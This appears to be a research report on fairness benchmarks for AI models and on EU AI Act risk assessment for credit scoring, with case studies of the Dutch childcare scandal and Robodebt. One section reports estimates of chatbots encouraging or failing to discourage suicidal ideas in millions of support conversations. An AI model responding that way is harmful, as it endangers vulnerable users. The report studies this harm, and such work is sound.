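On COMPAS, GPT-4o-mini with no examples in its prompt was about as accurate as the ordinary models (64%), but its racial gap in favourable predictions was 61 percentage points, compared with 29 for those models. With 16 examples, the gap ranged from 11 to 61 points depending on how Li and colleagues chose them. Each of these figures mostly reflects the prompt, so an AI risk assessment that reported one of them as "the model's bias" would be misleading.

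Results also differ between studies. Liu and colleagues found a gap of 48 points in GPT-3.5's true positive rates on Adult, while *DecodingTrust* found a gap of at most 20. The prompts had different wording and columns, the researchers may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, and *DecodingTrust* used only 200 rows. The test sets also had different base rates, but this does not directly explain the discrepancy, because a true positive rate covers only people above the income threshold.

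Li and colleagues also examined the common practice of testing language models on equal numbers of high and low earners from each group. Averaged over the eight prompting methods and the prompt without examples, GPT-4o-mini's demographic parity gap by sex was 7 points on 512 balanced rows and 16 points on 512 random ones. Its equal opportunity gap by sex was 9 points on both. Much of the apparent gain in fairness therefore came from removing the difference in base rates, which would still be present when a model is used. The equal opportunity gap by race was 9 points on the balanced rows and 17 on the random ones, but the second figure is imprecise because 512 random rows from Adult contain only about six Black high earners.

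### How Adult entered compliance testing

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) translates the broad principles of the European Union's AI Act into technical requirements for language models and matches these with existing benchmarks. One of its two tests for the requirement called "absence of discrimination" is "income fairness", a task from *DecodingTrust* in which the model judges from a person's attributes whether she earns more than a certain amount. *DecodingTrust* uses Adult for this task, so a test for a European law passed in 2024 is based on a survey of Americans from 1994.

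The score is one minus the average of two gaps between the sexes:

score = 1 − (demographic parity gap + equalized odds gap)/2

COMPL-AI does not count accuracy in this score, because it measures a model's abilities elsewhere. A model that answers "no" for everyone gets a perfect 1.00. On a sample with the same proportions as Adult, a model that made no mistakes would score about 0.90, because about 30% of the men and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000, a demographic parity gap of about 19 points.

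Two of the 12 models that Guldimann and colleagues tested, Yi-34B and Mistral-7B, scored 1.00. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.88, GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.83, Claude 3 Opus 0.82 and Qwen1.5-72B 0.68. The perfect scores could come from even-handed judgement or from giving everyone the same answer, and the score alone doesn't show which.

COMPL-AI then averages income fairness with a test of film recommendations. The model suggests 20 films by a given director, first to a user with a neutral description and then to one described as, for example, Muslim. The score is the number of films on both lists divided by the number of distinct films across the two lists. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.08, which is what two lists with three films in common would score (3/37). The formula does not correct for differences that would appear even if the same user asked twice.

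GPT-3.5 Turbo's average was 0.46. ETCentric's *‘EU AI Act Checker’ Holds Big AI Accountable for Compliance* repeats a Reuters report that the model got this "relatively low score" for discriminatory output. The average was low because of the films, but readers could easily take it as a finding about jobs or loans.

At the launch, the head of LatticeFlow AI said that any company could now evaluate its AI systems against this interpretation of the Act, according to its partner INSAIT, one of the research institutes behind COMPL-AI. A European Commission spokesperson was more cautious, calling the tool "a first step", according to ComplexDiscovery's *Evaluating AI Compliance*. Guldimann and colleagues warn that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that it tests a model in isolation from the system around it.

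The developers have since rebuilt the software and are replacing benchmarks that have become too easy for leading models. The new version's documentation, *COMPL-AI* (ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI), still lists the *DecodingTrust* test under "absence of discrimination". It also warns against directly comparing scores from the two versions.

### Question sets such as BBQ

Many tests of bias in language models use written questions instead of tables. In a typical item from BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the model must say who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is "unknown". A second version adds that the Christian confessed, to test whether the model will choose the correct answer when it contradicts the stereotype. BBQ covers nine categories, including some, such as disability, that German Credit, Adult and COMPAS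 do not record.

The leading models of 2025 answered nearly all of the BBQ questions correctly. HELM Safety, a group of five tests from Stanford University, includes BBQ but not German Credit, Adult or COMPAS. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists BBQ scores between 0.93 and 0.99 for six models. Yet the institute's *Indicator TrustLLM Benchmark* (2025) lists fairness scores of only 0.38 to 0.61 for seven models on TrustLLM, another collection of tests. Three models appear in both lists.

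| | BBQ | TrustLLM fairness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.93 | 0.45 |

Of the three models, Llama 4 Maverick scores lowest on BBQ and highest on TrustLLM. Results on BBQ and Adult can also differ. In COMPL-AI, Qwen1.5-72B scored 0.96 on BBQ but had the worst income fairness score of all 12 models. A model that avoids stereotypes when a question plainly invites one may still use sex as a clue when it judges a record, so a high BBQ score does not replace a test of decisions about people.

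### Could the models have memorized the answers?

All three datasets have been online for years, so a language model may have been trained on their rows and labels. Memorized labels could hide a gap in accuracy between groups. Suppose a model would correctly classify 80% of high-earning men and 60% of high-earning women whose records weren't in its training data. If it had memorized the correct label for half the test rows in each group, the rates would rise to 90% and 80%, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to 10. If it had memorized more of the men's rows than the women's, the gap could grow instead.

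The results make it unlikely that the models recalled the labels wholesale, though partial recall is harder to rule out. A model that had memorized Adult's labels and used them would score close to 100%, but the four stronger models scored between 75% and 83% without examples. GPT-3.5 classified nearly everyone in German Credit as a good risk, which it would not have done if it had recalled who defaulted.

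Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out leaked test data, but argue that it would more likely help the language models, which still did worse than the traditional methods. This supports their comparison, but a leak could still distort an estimate of how one language model would treat new applicants. COMPL-AI has a suitable kind of check, which gives a model the opening of a passage from a copyrighted book and measures how closely its continuation matches the original. It applies a similar check to email addresses. An assessor could give the model the first half of an Adult row and compare its continuation with the rest.

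### From guessing incomes to judging applicants

Adult tests predictions of people's incomes in 1994, which few people ask a chatbot for, so its gap does not estimate a harm that chatbot users are likely to suffer. The dataset can still be useful in research; *Generalizing Trust* (2025), for example, uses the reconstructed Adult to study whether fairness carries over from a small language model to a larger one.

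Adult's task is odd, but testing language models on structured records still makes sense because employers already use these models to screen and rank job applicants. The prompt then includes an applicant's age, education, occupation and working hours, much as it does in *DecodingTrust*. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's answers changed when the prompt no longer mentioned sex, which is a good reason to look for the same effect in hiring systems.

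The effect is unlikely to be the same size in hiring. An employer would ask the model about suitability for a particular job, and an application contains a name, a work history and paragraphs of free text that Adult lacks. The employer could measure the effect directly by submitting each application twice, changing only the details that indicate the applicant's sex. If the model recommended 300 of 1,000 applicants for interview when the applications indicated men and 260 when they indicated women, the difference of 40 would be due to the change, apart from random variation in the model's answers. This test needs no target label, so the employer does not have to decide which applicants would have done the job well.

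## Which harms of deployed systems would these benchmarks miss?

Testing on German Credit, Adult or COMPAS would not have revealed the main harms in four well-documented cases: an American algorithm that chose patients for extra care, a Dutch model that picked families for fraud checks, an Australian scheme that demanded repayment of welfare benefits, and chatbots that people confided in about suicide. The benchmarks can reveal unequal error rates between the groups they record, but these harms involved things the datasets leave out.

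A hospital's model cannot run on records of bank customers, so the benchmarks cannot be used to test it directly. It is fairer to ask whether the developers would have noticed the harm by running the same kind of test on their own records, with a ready-made target label, one or two common protected attributes and the usual fairness measures.

| Missing element | Example | Why the usual test misses it |
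|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | The American algorithm predicted cost instead of illness | The test treats the label as correct |
| Unrecorded identities | The Dutch model used citizenship | None of the three datasets has a column for citizenship |
| Errors that harm all groups alike | The Australian scheme claimed debts that people did not owe | Fairness measures compare groups, so equal errors produce no gap |
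| What officials do with a score | Dutch officials stopped payments to the families the model selected | The test ends with the prediction |
| Effects that build up over time | Dutch families fell into debt and lost their homes | Each row has a single outcome |
| Absence of appeal | Dutch parents could not learn what they had done wrong | No column records explanations, complaints or corrections |
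| Speech and images | Chatbots failed to discourage self-harm | The rows hold only numbers and categories |

### The choice of target

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help from nurses and doctors. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to find suitable patients. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. Outside researchers discovered the fault that Jacobs and Wallach describe, using cost as a proxy for need, because they got access to one of these algorithms. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

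The algorithm did not use race, and its cost predictions were well calibrated. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care in the following year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses, so ranking patients by accurately predicted cost placed Black patients too low for their level of need.

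A demographic parity test would have misleadingly shown a small advantage for Black patients. They accounted for 12% of the yearly records but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the hospital was putting forward about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white ones. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share rose to 46.5%, which means selecting about 11.7% of Black patients and 1.8% of white ones. Matching patients by illness thus widened the demographic parity gap from less than 2 percentage points to about 10. A developer who aimed for parity would have taken places away from Black patients, although their level of illness called for giving them more.

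The researchers also trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target label.

| Target label | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

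A hospital could defend any of these labels as a sign of who would benefit from the programme, yet the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first label to the last. Researchers who compare methods on a benchmark usually accept its label, so they get no practice choosing one.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Switching to a label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, without any special fairness method. The number of recorded conditions is also a proxy for health. Black patients in the hospital study made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9), so doctors may have missed more of their illnesses, which would make the real gap larger.

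### Identities without a column

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and settles the exact amount later. In 2013, the tax authorities began using a model that scored applications by the risk that they contained errors. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave higher risk scores to applicants without it.

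The authorities also kept information about second nationalities that they should have deleted in 2014. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the system still listed more than 1.4 million people as dual nationals in May 2018. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) judged this use of nationality discriminatory, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. In its decision, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million.

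None of the three benchmarks records citizenship, second nationality or language. The closest columns are native country in Adult and foreign-worker status in German Credit. Adult doesn't distinguish a woman born in the United States who also has a Mexican passport from one who doesn't. A developer who used the benchmarks to decide which groups to compare would probably have tested the Dutch model by sex and age.

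The tax authorities had recorded nationality, so comparing risk scores by nationality could have revealed the difference. A simpler check was to read the model's list of inputs, which included citizenship. But parents, journalists and oversight bodies could not get meaningful information about how the model worked, and Amnesty International found that the authorities had not assessed its effects on human rights before using it.

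Some harms fall on people who combine a recorded trait, such as age, with an unrecorded one, such as sexual orientation. Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2024), in *AI for All*, mention the dating service Tinder Plus, whose pricing algorithm charged more to users over 30 and to gay and lesbian users aged 18 to 29. A test by age would have found the first difference but hidden the second in the average for young users, unless the tester also knew users' sexual orientation.

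### Errors that produce no gap

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and, in many cases, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. It then compared the result with the income they had reported while receiving benefits.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing in the other half, when she received a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. She correctly reported no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 across the year as A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the scheme calculates that she was entitled to nothing and bills her for A$6,500 she does not owe.

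People who received such demands often had to find old payslips to disprove them. Their complaints and tribunal rulings drew attention to the fault. In November 2019 the government conceded in a test case that a debt based on averaged income was unlawful. In June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Some of them may have owed money, but averaging could not establish who did or how much.

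A system can make errors on this scale and still pass every common fairness test. Suppose an agency pays benefits to 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and has overpaid 50 people in each group.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid | 50 | 50 |
| Overpaid, and accused | 40 | 40 |
| Not overpaid, but accused | 200 | 200 |
| All accused | 240 | 240 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 21% | 21% |
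| Share of accusations that are correct | 17% | 17% |

Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all hold exactly, and the predictive values are equal too. The fairness score would therefore be perfect, even though 400 of the 480 people accused owe nothing. An ordinary accuracy check would expose the problem, provided that somebody compared a sample of the claimed debts with payslips.

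Robodebt's error rate was probably much higher for people with irregular earnings than for people with steady earnings. Averaging income does no harm to a person who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it misjudges casual and seasonal workers, and students who work only in the holidays. Irregular earnings are not a protected attribute, and Adult, the benchmark with the most detail about work, records weekly hours but not how pay varies during the year.

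### What happens after the score

A score harms people through what others do with it. Judges, for example, can depart from COMPAS recommendations. At the American hospital, doctors received information about every patient above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enrol them, so in principle they could have corrected the algorithm's bias.

Doctors hardly corrected the algorithm's bias when enrolling patients. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues credit the doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, but the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% was not statistically significant in their own test. An AI risk assessment that assumed doctors would catch such errors would have underestimated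 the risk.

In the Dutch case, officials made the consequences of a high score much worse. According to Amnesty International, the authorities suspended payments as soon as the model selected a family. An official then reviewed the application without knowing why the model had given it a high score. Parents could have to repay everything they had received because of a missing signature. The authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud checks, which gave them a reason to keep demanding repayment even when the accusation was weak.

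A table of error rates counts each family wrongly accused of fraud as one false positive, but the same accusation could cost a poor family much more than a rich one. The Dutch childcare benefit refunds up to 96% of childcare costs for families with low incomes and 33.3% for those with high incomes. A low-income family that spends €8,000 can therefore receive €7,680, and a high-income family €2,664. If both forget a signature and officials label them fraudsters, the poorer family owes almost three times as much. Its debt also exceeds €3,000, above which the authorities automatically assumed intent or gross negligence and refused repayment in instalments.

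Parents who asked what evidence was missing often got no answer, and an error rate does not reflect this. Two agencies that each wrongly stop payments to 50 of 1,000 families have the same false positive rate, even if one explains its decisions and restores 45 of the payments within a month, while the other does far more harm by leaving all 50 families without money for years.

Harm also accumulates, and Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* that predicting one short-term outcome can hide long-term and indirect effects. In their example, a single parent applies for a scholarship that would let her work fewer hours and study more, which would raise her grades and her chance of getting into law school. If she is wrongly refused, she loses more than the scholarship, but a dataset about scholarships would record only whether she got one.

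Repeated decisions can widen a small gap. Suppose lenders wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants from one group and 12% from another, and each person applies ten times. If the decisions are independent, 65% of the first group (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and 72% of the second (1 − 0.88¹⁰) will be wrongly refused at least once, so the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 7. It would grow further if one refusal made the next more likely, as it might when lenders can see earlier refusals.

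The effects of the Dutch childcare benefit scandal spread well beyond the benefit itself. Families lost their homes, and some parents became ill or divorced. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, although the number alone does not show how many removals resulted from the scandal. The affair brought down the Dutch government in January 2021, and courts are still dealing with it. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a set of parliamentary questions by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), reports that a court in The Hague has held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, in a ruling published on 25 November 2026.

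The number of victims remains disputed. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports the newspaper NRC's finding that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 people who were not really victims. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, alongside harsh laws and the refusal to explain decisions. Better predictions would have spared some families, but anyone the model still selected would have faced the same officials and rules.

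### Words and images

Several families have sued chatbot companies over the suicides of relatives, often teenagers, who had confided in a chatbot for a long time. The lawsuits allege that the products lacked adequate safeguards. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, agreed to settle such lawsuits.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, estimated how many chatbot conversations in the United States involved a user seeking support about suicide or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged the idea or failed to discourage it. They had no complete records, so they combined survey data and web traffic with figures from OpenAI, which reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

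| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | About 4 million | About 12 million |
| Chatbot encouraged the idea or failed to discourage it | About 2.4 million | About 4 million |
| Share that went wrong | 60% | 33% |

The share fell by almost half because newer models responded better, but the number rose because many more people were using chatbots. A benchmark score is a share, like the last row, so it would show only the improvement.

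These estimates are rough and may be too high, because they apply one company's figures to the whole industry and OpenAI's figures on good and bad responses came from especially difficult conversations. A bad response also does not mean that the user came to harm. Even if the true numbers were ten times smaller, hundreds of thousands of conversations would have gone wrong each year.

A test on Adult could not have revealed any of this, even in the form that researchers use for language models. In that test, the model makes one guess about a stranger's income, whereas the harm here arises from a long exchange with the user. The dataset also leaves out everyone under 17, and some of the users at risk are that young. Question sets such as BBQ would also miss the problem because they test for stereotypes.

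Text and images can also cause harm through how they portray people's identity. Shams and colleagues list cases in which ChatGPT showed gender bias in recommendation letters and Google's image search misrepresented the jobs that women do. If everyone in a test received a letter, the success rate would be equal for both sexes, and someone would have to read the letters to notice that they described women as less able.

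### How many recorded incidents would the benchmarks catch?

No published study appears to have measured what share of recorded AI incidents a test on the three datasets would have caught. The argument therefore relies on four cases, which show that such a test can miss serious harms but not how often it does. They are also unusually large and well documented, so they may not be typical.

Shams and colleagues examined two databases that collect public reports of harm from AI around the world, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and AIAAIC. They judged whether each incident involved an aspect of identity, such as race, age or religion. One incident can count under several of these.

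| | AIID | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents examined | 551 | 310 |
| Related to identity | 189 (34%) | 144 (46%) |
| Not related to identity | 282 (51%) | 116 (37%) |
| Not enough information | 80 (15%) | 50 (16%) |
| Race | 78 | 62 |
| Gender | 60 | 36 |
| Age | 24 | 40 |
| Geographic location | 21 | 23 |
| Socio-economic status | 20 | 26 |

About half of the AIID incidents, such as malfunctions of surgical robots, had no apparent connection with identity, so comparing groups would probably not have revealed them. The benchmarks would also miss some identity-related incidents, such as racist image labels and biased search results, which tabular data cannot represent. Another 19 incidents involve religion, which none of the three datasets records.

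The classification also depends partly on judgement. Two researchers independently sorted the first 100 AIID incidents and disagreed on 26, although they later reached agreement. One researcher then classified the full set.

The larger problem is how incidents get into the databases. Reporting was voluntary, and Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of AIID's 657 incidents as of May 2024. Of AIAAIC's 905 incidents, 46.9% came from the United States and 2.3% from India. Banking and financial services accounted for 4.4%, compared with 21.3% for media, entertainment, sports and the arts. Journalists can see a fake video of a celebrity much more easily than an unfair credit score, so these shares don't measure how much harm AI does in each sector.

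Mengesha and colleagues divide how a harm enters an incident database into six stages. Someone must detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, record it, and report it. The report must then be picked up by the database and accepted as an incident. Small differences in the chance of passing each stage multiply. If one kind of harm had a 90% chance at each stage, about 53% of cases would enter the database. If another had a 50% chance, fewer than 2% would. Even if both harms were equally common, the first would appear 34 times as often.

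Their example of a harm that is likely to go unrecorded is a credit-scoring model that penalizes people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No single applicant can afford to sue, journalists do not notice, and the lender eventually replaces the model. This is close to the kind of harm that German Credit is supposed to represent. Counting recorded incidents could therefore make the benchmarks look less useful than they are, because incident databases tend to miss slow, statistical harms that a comparison between groups might reveal.

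Incident databases can show that a type of harm exists, but their counts don't indicate how common it is. In the OECD's incident monitor, which gathers news stories automatically, Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries for 2025 that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained. Their own estimate for the same year was about 4 million conversations.

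### What the benchmarks can reveal

Researchers who use these datasets can fairly reply that they use them to compare methods, not to predict scandals. Nobody who tests a fairness intervention on Adult promises that it will prevent unlawful debts. The objection applies only when someone cites the result as evidence that a particular system is safe, which COMPL-AI's income test makes easy.

The benchmarks can also reveal when a model wrongly refuses or accuses one group more often than another. Comparing error rates will show this if the label is sound and the data record the right groups. COMPAS is the best example because its dataset is a record of a deployed system. Broward County could have run ProPublica's comparison of false positive rates itself, before anyone outside noticed the racial gap.

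The fairness calculations used on these benchmarks also work on other records. Weerts and colleagues mention computer vision systems that make more errors on images of women with darker skin than on images of men with lighter skin. A tester can find this disparity by comparing error rates, as with COMPAS, but needs a collection of photographs. Obermeyer and colleagues also used an ordinary calibration check, and found the bias because they ran it on illness as well as on cost.

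Weerts and colleagues write that a fairness assessment may sometimes lead a practitioner to argue against using a system at all. Benchmark studies are badly suited to reaching that conclusion because they rank models against one another, so some model always comes first. For Robodebt, the right decision was to stop averaging people's incomes, and ranking different ways to average them would not have led to that decision.

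## What evidence should a risk assessment use, and what can the benchmarks add?

An AI risk assessment should rest mainly on tests of the system with the people it will assess and under the conditions in which staff will use it. Public benchmarks can help developers catch mistakes in their code and decide which methods to try, but they provide no information about a particular lender's applicants, staff or complaints.

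### What the rules ask of testing data

The EU's AI Act classes systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The European Commission's page of official examples, *Essential Services*, includes scoring for consumer credit and mortgages. The Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it, so a bank that uses a model it built has both sets of duties. The European Commission's *Article 9*, *Article 10* and *Article 27* give the texts of the three articles that matter most for evidence.

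| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Provider | Identify foreseeable risks, test before launch against measures and thresholds set in advance, and take account of data gathered after launch |
| 10, data | Provider | Use training and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose |
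| 27, fundamental rights | Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of credit scoring or of life and health insurance pricing | Describe how the organization will use the system, whom it may harm and how, who will oversee it, and how people can complain |

Under Article 10, the data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Providers must consider their assumptions about what the data measure, so a provider that used rearrest as a proxy for reoffending would have to address that choice.

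These duties do not bind lenders yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed all three articles until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, partly because the technical standards were late. It also exempts most systems already in use on that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that launches a model in 2026 and never redesigns it may therefore never have to meet Article 10. Other lenders get more time but not materially less work, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

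Under NIST's voluntary framework, organizations should similarly demonstrate a system's performance in conditions like those of its use and document how far the results generalize, according to the text reproduced on myctrl.tools. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework* lists more specific actions that NIST suggests, such as breaking results down by race, age or ability and recording how the test setting differs from the real one. Organizations should also document the risks they cannot or will not measure, according to NIST's *Measure*. The guidance may change, because the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), and a revision is in progress.

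### Would the three datasets qualify?

Suppose a German bank is assessing a model for consumer loans of up to €10,000 in 2026.

| Requirement | German Credit | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to repayment | Yes | No, it records income | No, it records arrests |
| Representative of the bank's applicants | No: borrowers from 1973–1975, with bad credits oversampled and refused applicants missing | No: working Americans in 1994 | No: defendants in one Florida county |
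| Suited to the setting | Partly: German bank loans, half a century old | No | No |
| Free of errors, as far as possible | No: nobody can recover the borrowers' sex | Mostly, with some missing entries | No: the usual file wrongly includes 998 people |

German Credit comes closest to providing suitable evidence but still falls short. A young applicant in 2026 may be paying off several purchases from online shops, but the dataset records only whether a borrower had another instalment plan with a bank or store, not how many. Article 10 of the EU AI Act allows a provider to meet its requirements with a combination of datasets, but combining these three would still leave out recent applicants.

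The bank may still run its code on German Credit. It just can't use the result in place of a test on suitable data.

### Working through the lender's assessment

The bank first has to define the decision. Comparing approval rates may be enough if the score affects only approval, but if it also sets the interest rate, two groups with equal approval rates can still be charged different rates. On €10,000 borrowed for a year, a borrower charged 9% pays €300 more than one charged 6%. The people affected include applicants, relatives who share their debts, and people the process discourages from applying, who will not appear in the bank's records. The model can harm people by refusing those who would repay or by approving those who cannot afford the loan.

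Past incidents can suggest harms that the bank has not thought of. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that compares a new product with 2,034 incidents from the AIAAIC repository. OpenAI's GPT-4o classifies the product and each incident by eight features, such as application domain, target users and type of output. A ranking model then ranks the incidents by matching features and similar wording, and the tool shows the five most relevant.

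A language model acting as judge preferred these suggestions to those of a generic method in 86% of comparisons. But GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance ratings used in training, so the figure is mostly evidence that language models find the suggestions plausible, not that the harms will occur. AIAAIC also contains few banking cases, although incidents from other fields can be useful. A bank that considered the Dutch childcare scandal, for instance, would ask what happens to a customer after a bad score.

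The bank then chooses which groups to compare. Discrimination law sets the minimum list, and the bank can use local knowledge to add others, perhaps recent migrants with no German credit history. According to the Act's recitals, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, deployers know the context of use best and could involve representatives of affected groups. If the bank had copied its groups from a benchmark paper, it would probably have compared people only by sex and age.

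Next come the thresholds, which Article 9 requires before testing. Suppose the bank decides that creditworthy applicants aged 25 or under must have the same chance of approval as older ones to within 3 percentage points, and that the whole 95% interval must fall inside that limit. If about 80% of creditworthy people in each group get a loan and the measured gap is zero, the number needed in each group is

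*n* = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96 / 0.03)² ≈ 1,370

If the measured gap is 1 point, the bank needs about 3,070. German Credit has 110 young borrowers with good credit.

To count creditworthy people, the bank also needs to know whether refused applicants would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a random sample of them, as in this invented example.

| | 25 or under | Over 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
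| Approved by the model | 500 | 700 |
| Approved, and repaid | 450 | 630 |
| Refused by the model | 500 | 300 |
| Refused, but given a loan at random | 100 | 60 |
| Repaid in that sample | 80 | 36 |
| Estimated number of refused applicants who would repay | 400 | 180 |
| Estimated true positive rate | 53% | 78% |

In both groups, 90% of the people the model approved repaid, so ordinary loan records would show no difference. The sample shows a 25-point gap in the true positive rate. Without the sample, the bank could say only that this rate was between 47% and 100% for the young and between 68% and 100% for everyone else.

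Forty-four people in the experiment's sample did not repay, so the bank lost money and they ended up with debts they could not manage. Smaller loans would limit both harms. Instead of running the experiment, the bank could check whether refused applicants later repaid another lender, but that would cover only those whom another lender accepted.

A test of the model also leaves out loan officers' decisions. During a pilot, the bank could show officers the score for a random half of applications. If officers approved 68% of older and 64% of younger applicants without the score, and 70% and 61% with it, the score would have widened the gap from 4 points to 9. With 2,000 applicants in each of the four groups, this 5-point change would have a margin of error of about 4 points. The COMPAS data have no such comparison group.

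After launch, the bank can follow approvals and overruled scores week by week, but defaults may take months or years to appear. Changes in who applies give an earlier warning that the original test results may no longer hold, for example if an advertising campaign doubles the share of students among applicants. Article 27 requires deployers to update their assessment when such facts change.

### Where a public benchmark helps

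A benchmark is most useful before the bank uses its customers' records. A programmer can run new code on it and compare the output with published results. On the usual two-year COMPAS file, a correct program should return false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. If it returns 28% and 48%, somebody has probably reversed the labels, since those are the false negative rates.

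The bank can also use public data to compare candidate methods. This might rule out a method that often fails to produce a usable model, or one that handles only two groups when the bank needs six. A large collection such as FairGround would be a better basis for a shortlist than the three old datasets. The bank would still have to compare the shortlisted methods on its own records, because their ranking may change. It cannot learn from any public dataset how its refused applicants would have repaid, or when its loan officers overrule the score.

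### Measuring gaps without identity data

The bank knows its applicants' ages but probably not their ethnicity, religion or disabilities. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a guide from the American non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, describes five ways to look for disparities among real people. The table applies them to the bank.

| Method | What the bank could do | Main difficulty |
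|---|---|---|
| Collection | Ask applicants to state their ethnicity in a voluntary survey | People who answer may differ from those who don't |
| Observation or inference | Estimate ethnicity from names | The bank will label some people wrongly, and none of them chose the label |
| Surrogate characteristics | Compare approval rates between neighbourhoods | A gap between places may differ from the gap between ethnic groups |
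| Auxiliary datasets | Link applications to records that include ethnicity | Few such records exist in Germany, and access may be unlawful |
| Cohort discovery | Have a program search for clusters of applicants with high refusal rates | A cluster may be due to chance or have no clear meaning |

Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the bank approves 70% of the ethnic majority and 50% of a minority, and 80% of the people in each guessed group really belong to it. The bank would measure approval rates of 66% (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50) and 54%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. This assumes the mistakes are unrelated to approval. If the method mainly recognizes minority applicants from poor neighbourhoods, it could exaggerate the gap instead. Bogen advises using inference with great care and clearly distinguishing the characteristics people have from those that others perceive or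 infer.

Some methods do not need data about real people's identities. Bogen gives the example of testing a CV-scanning system with fictional names common in different communities before it screens real applicants. The bank could do the same with invented loan applications that differ only in name or citizenship, but this would miss a gap that arises because one group has lower incomes or shorter credit histories. Bogen also recommends interviewing the people affected and reviewing a system's design to work out whom it might harm.

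If the bank does collect identity data, it can replace names with codes, give access only to a separate team, and publish only totals. Secure multi-party computation, a form of cryptography, would let the bank and another organization calculate approval rates by ethnicity without showing each other their records. Differential privacy adds random noise to hide each person's contribution. Noise of about five people hardly affects a count of 2,000 but makes a count of ten nearly useless, so this method reduces accuracy most for the small groups about which the least is known.

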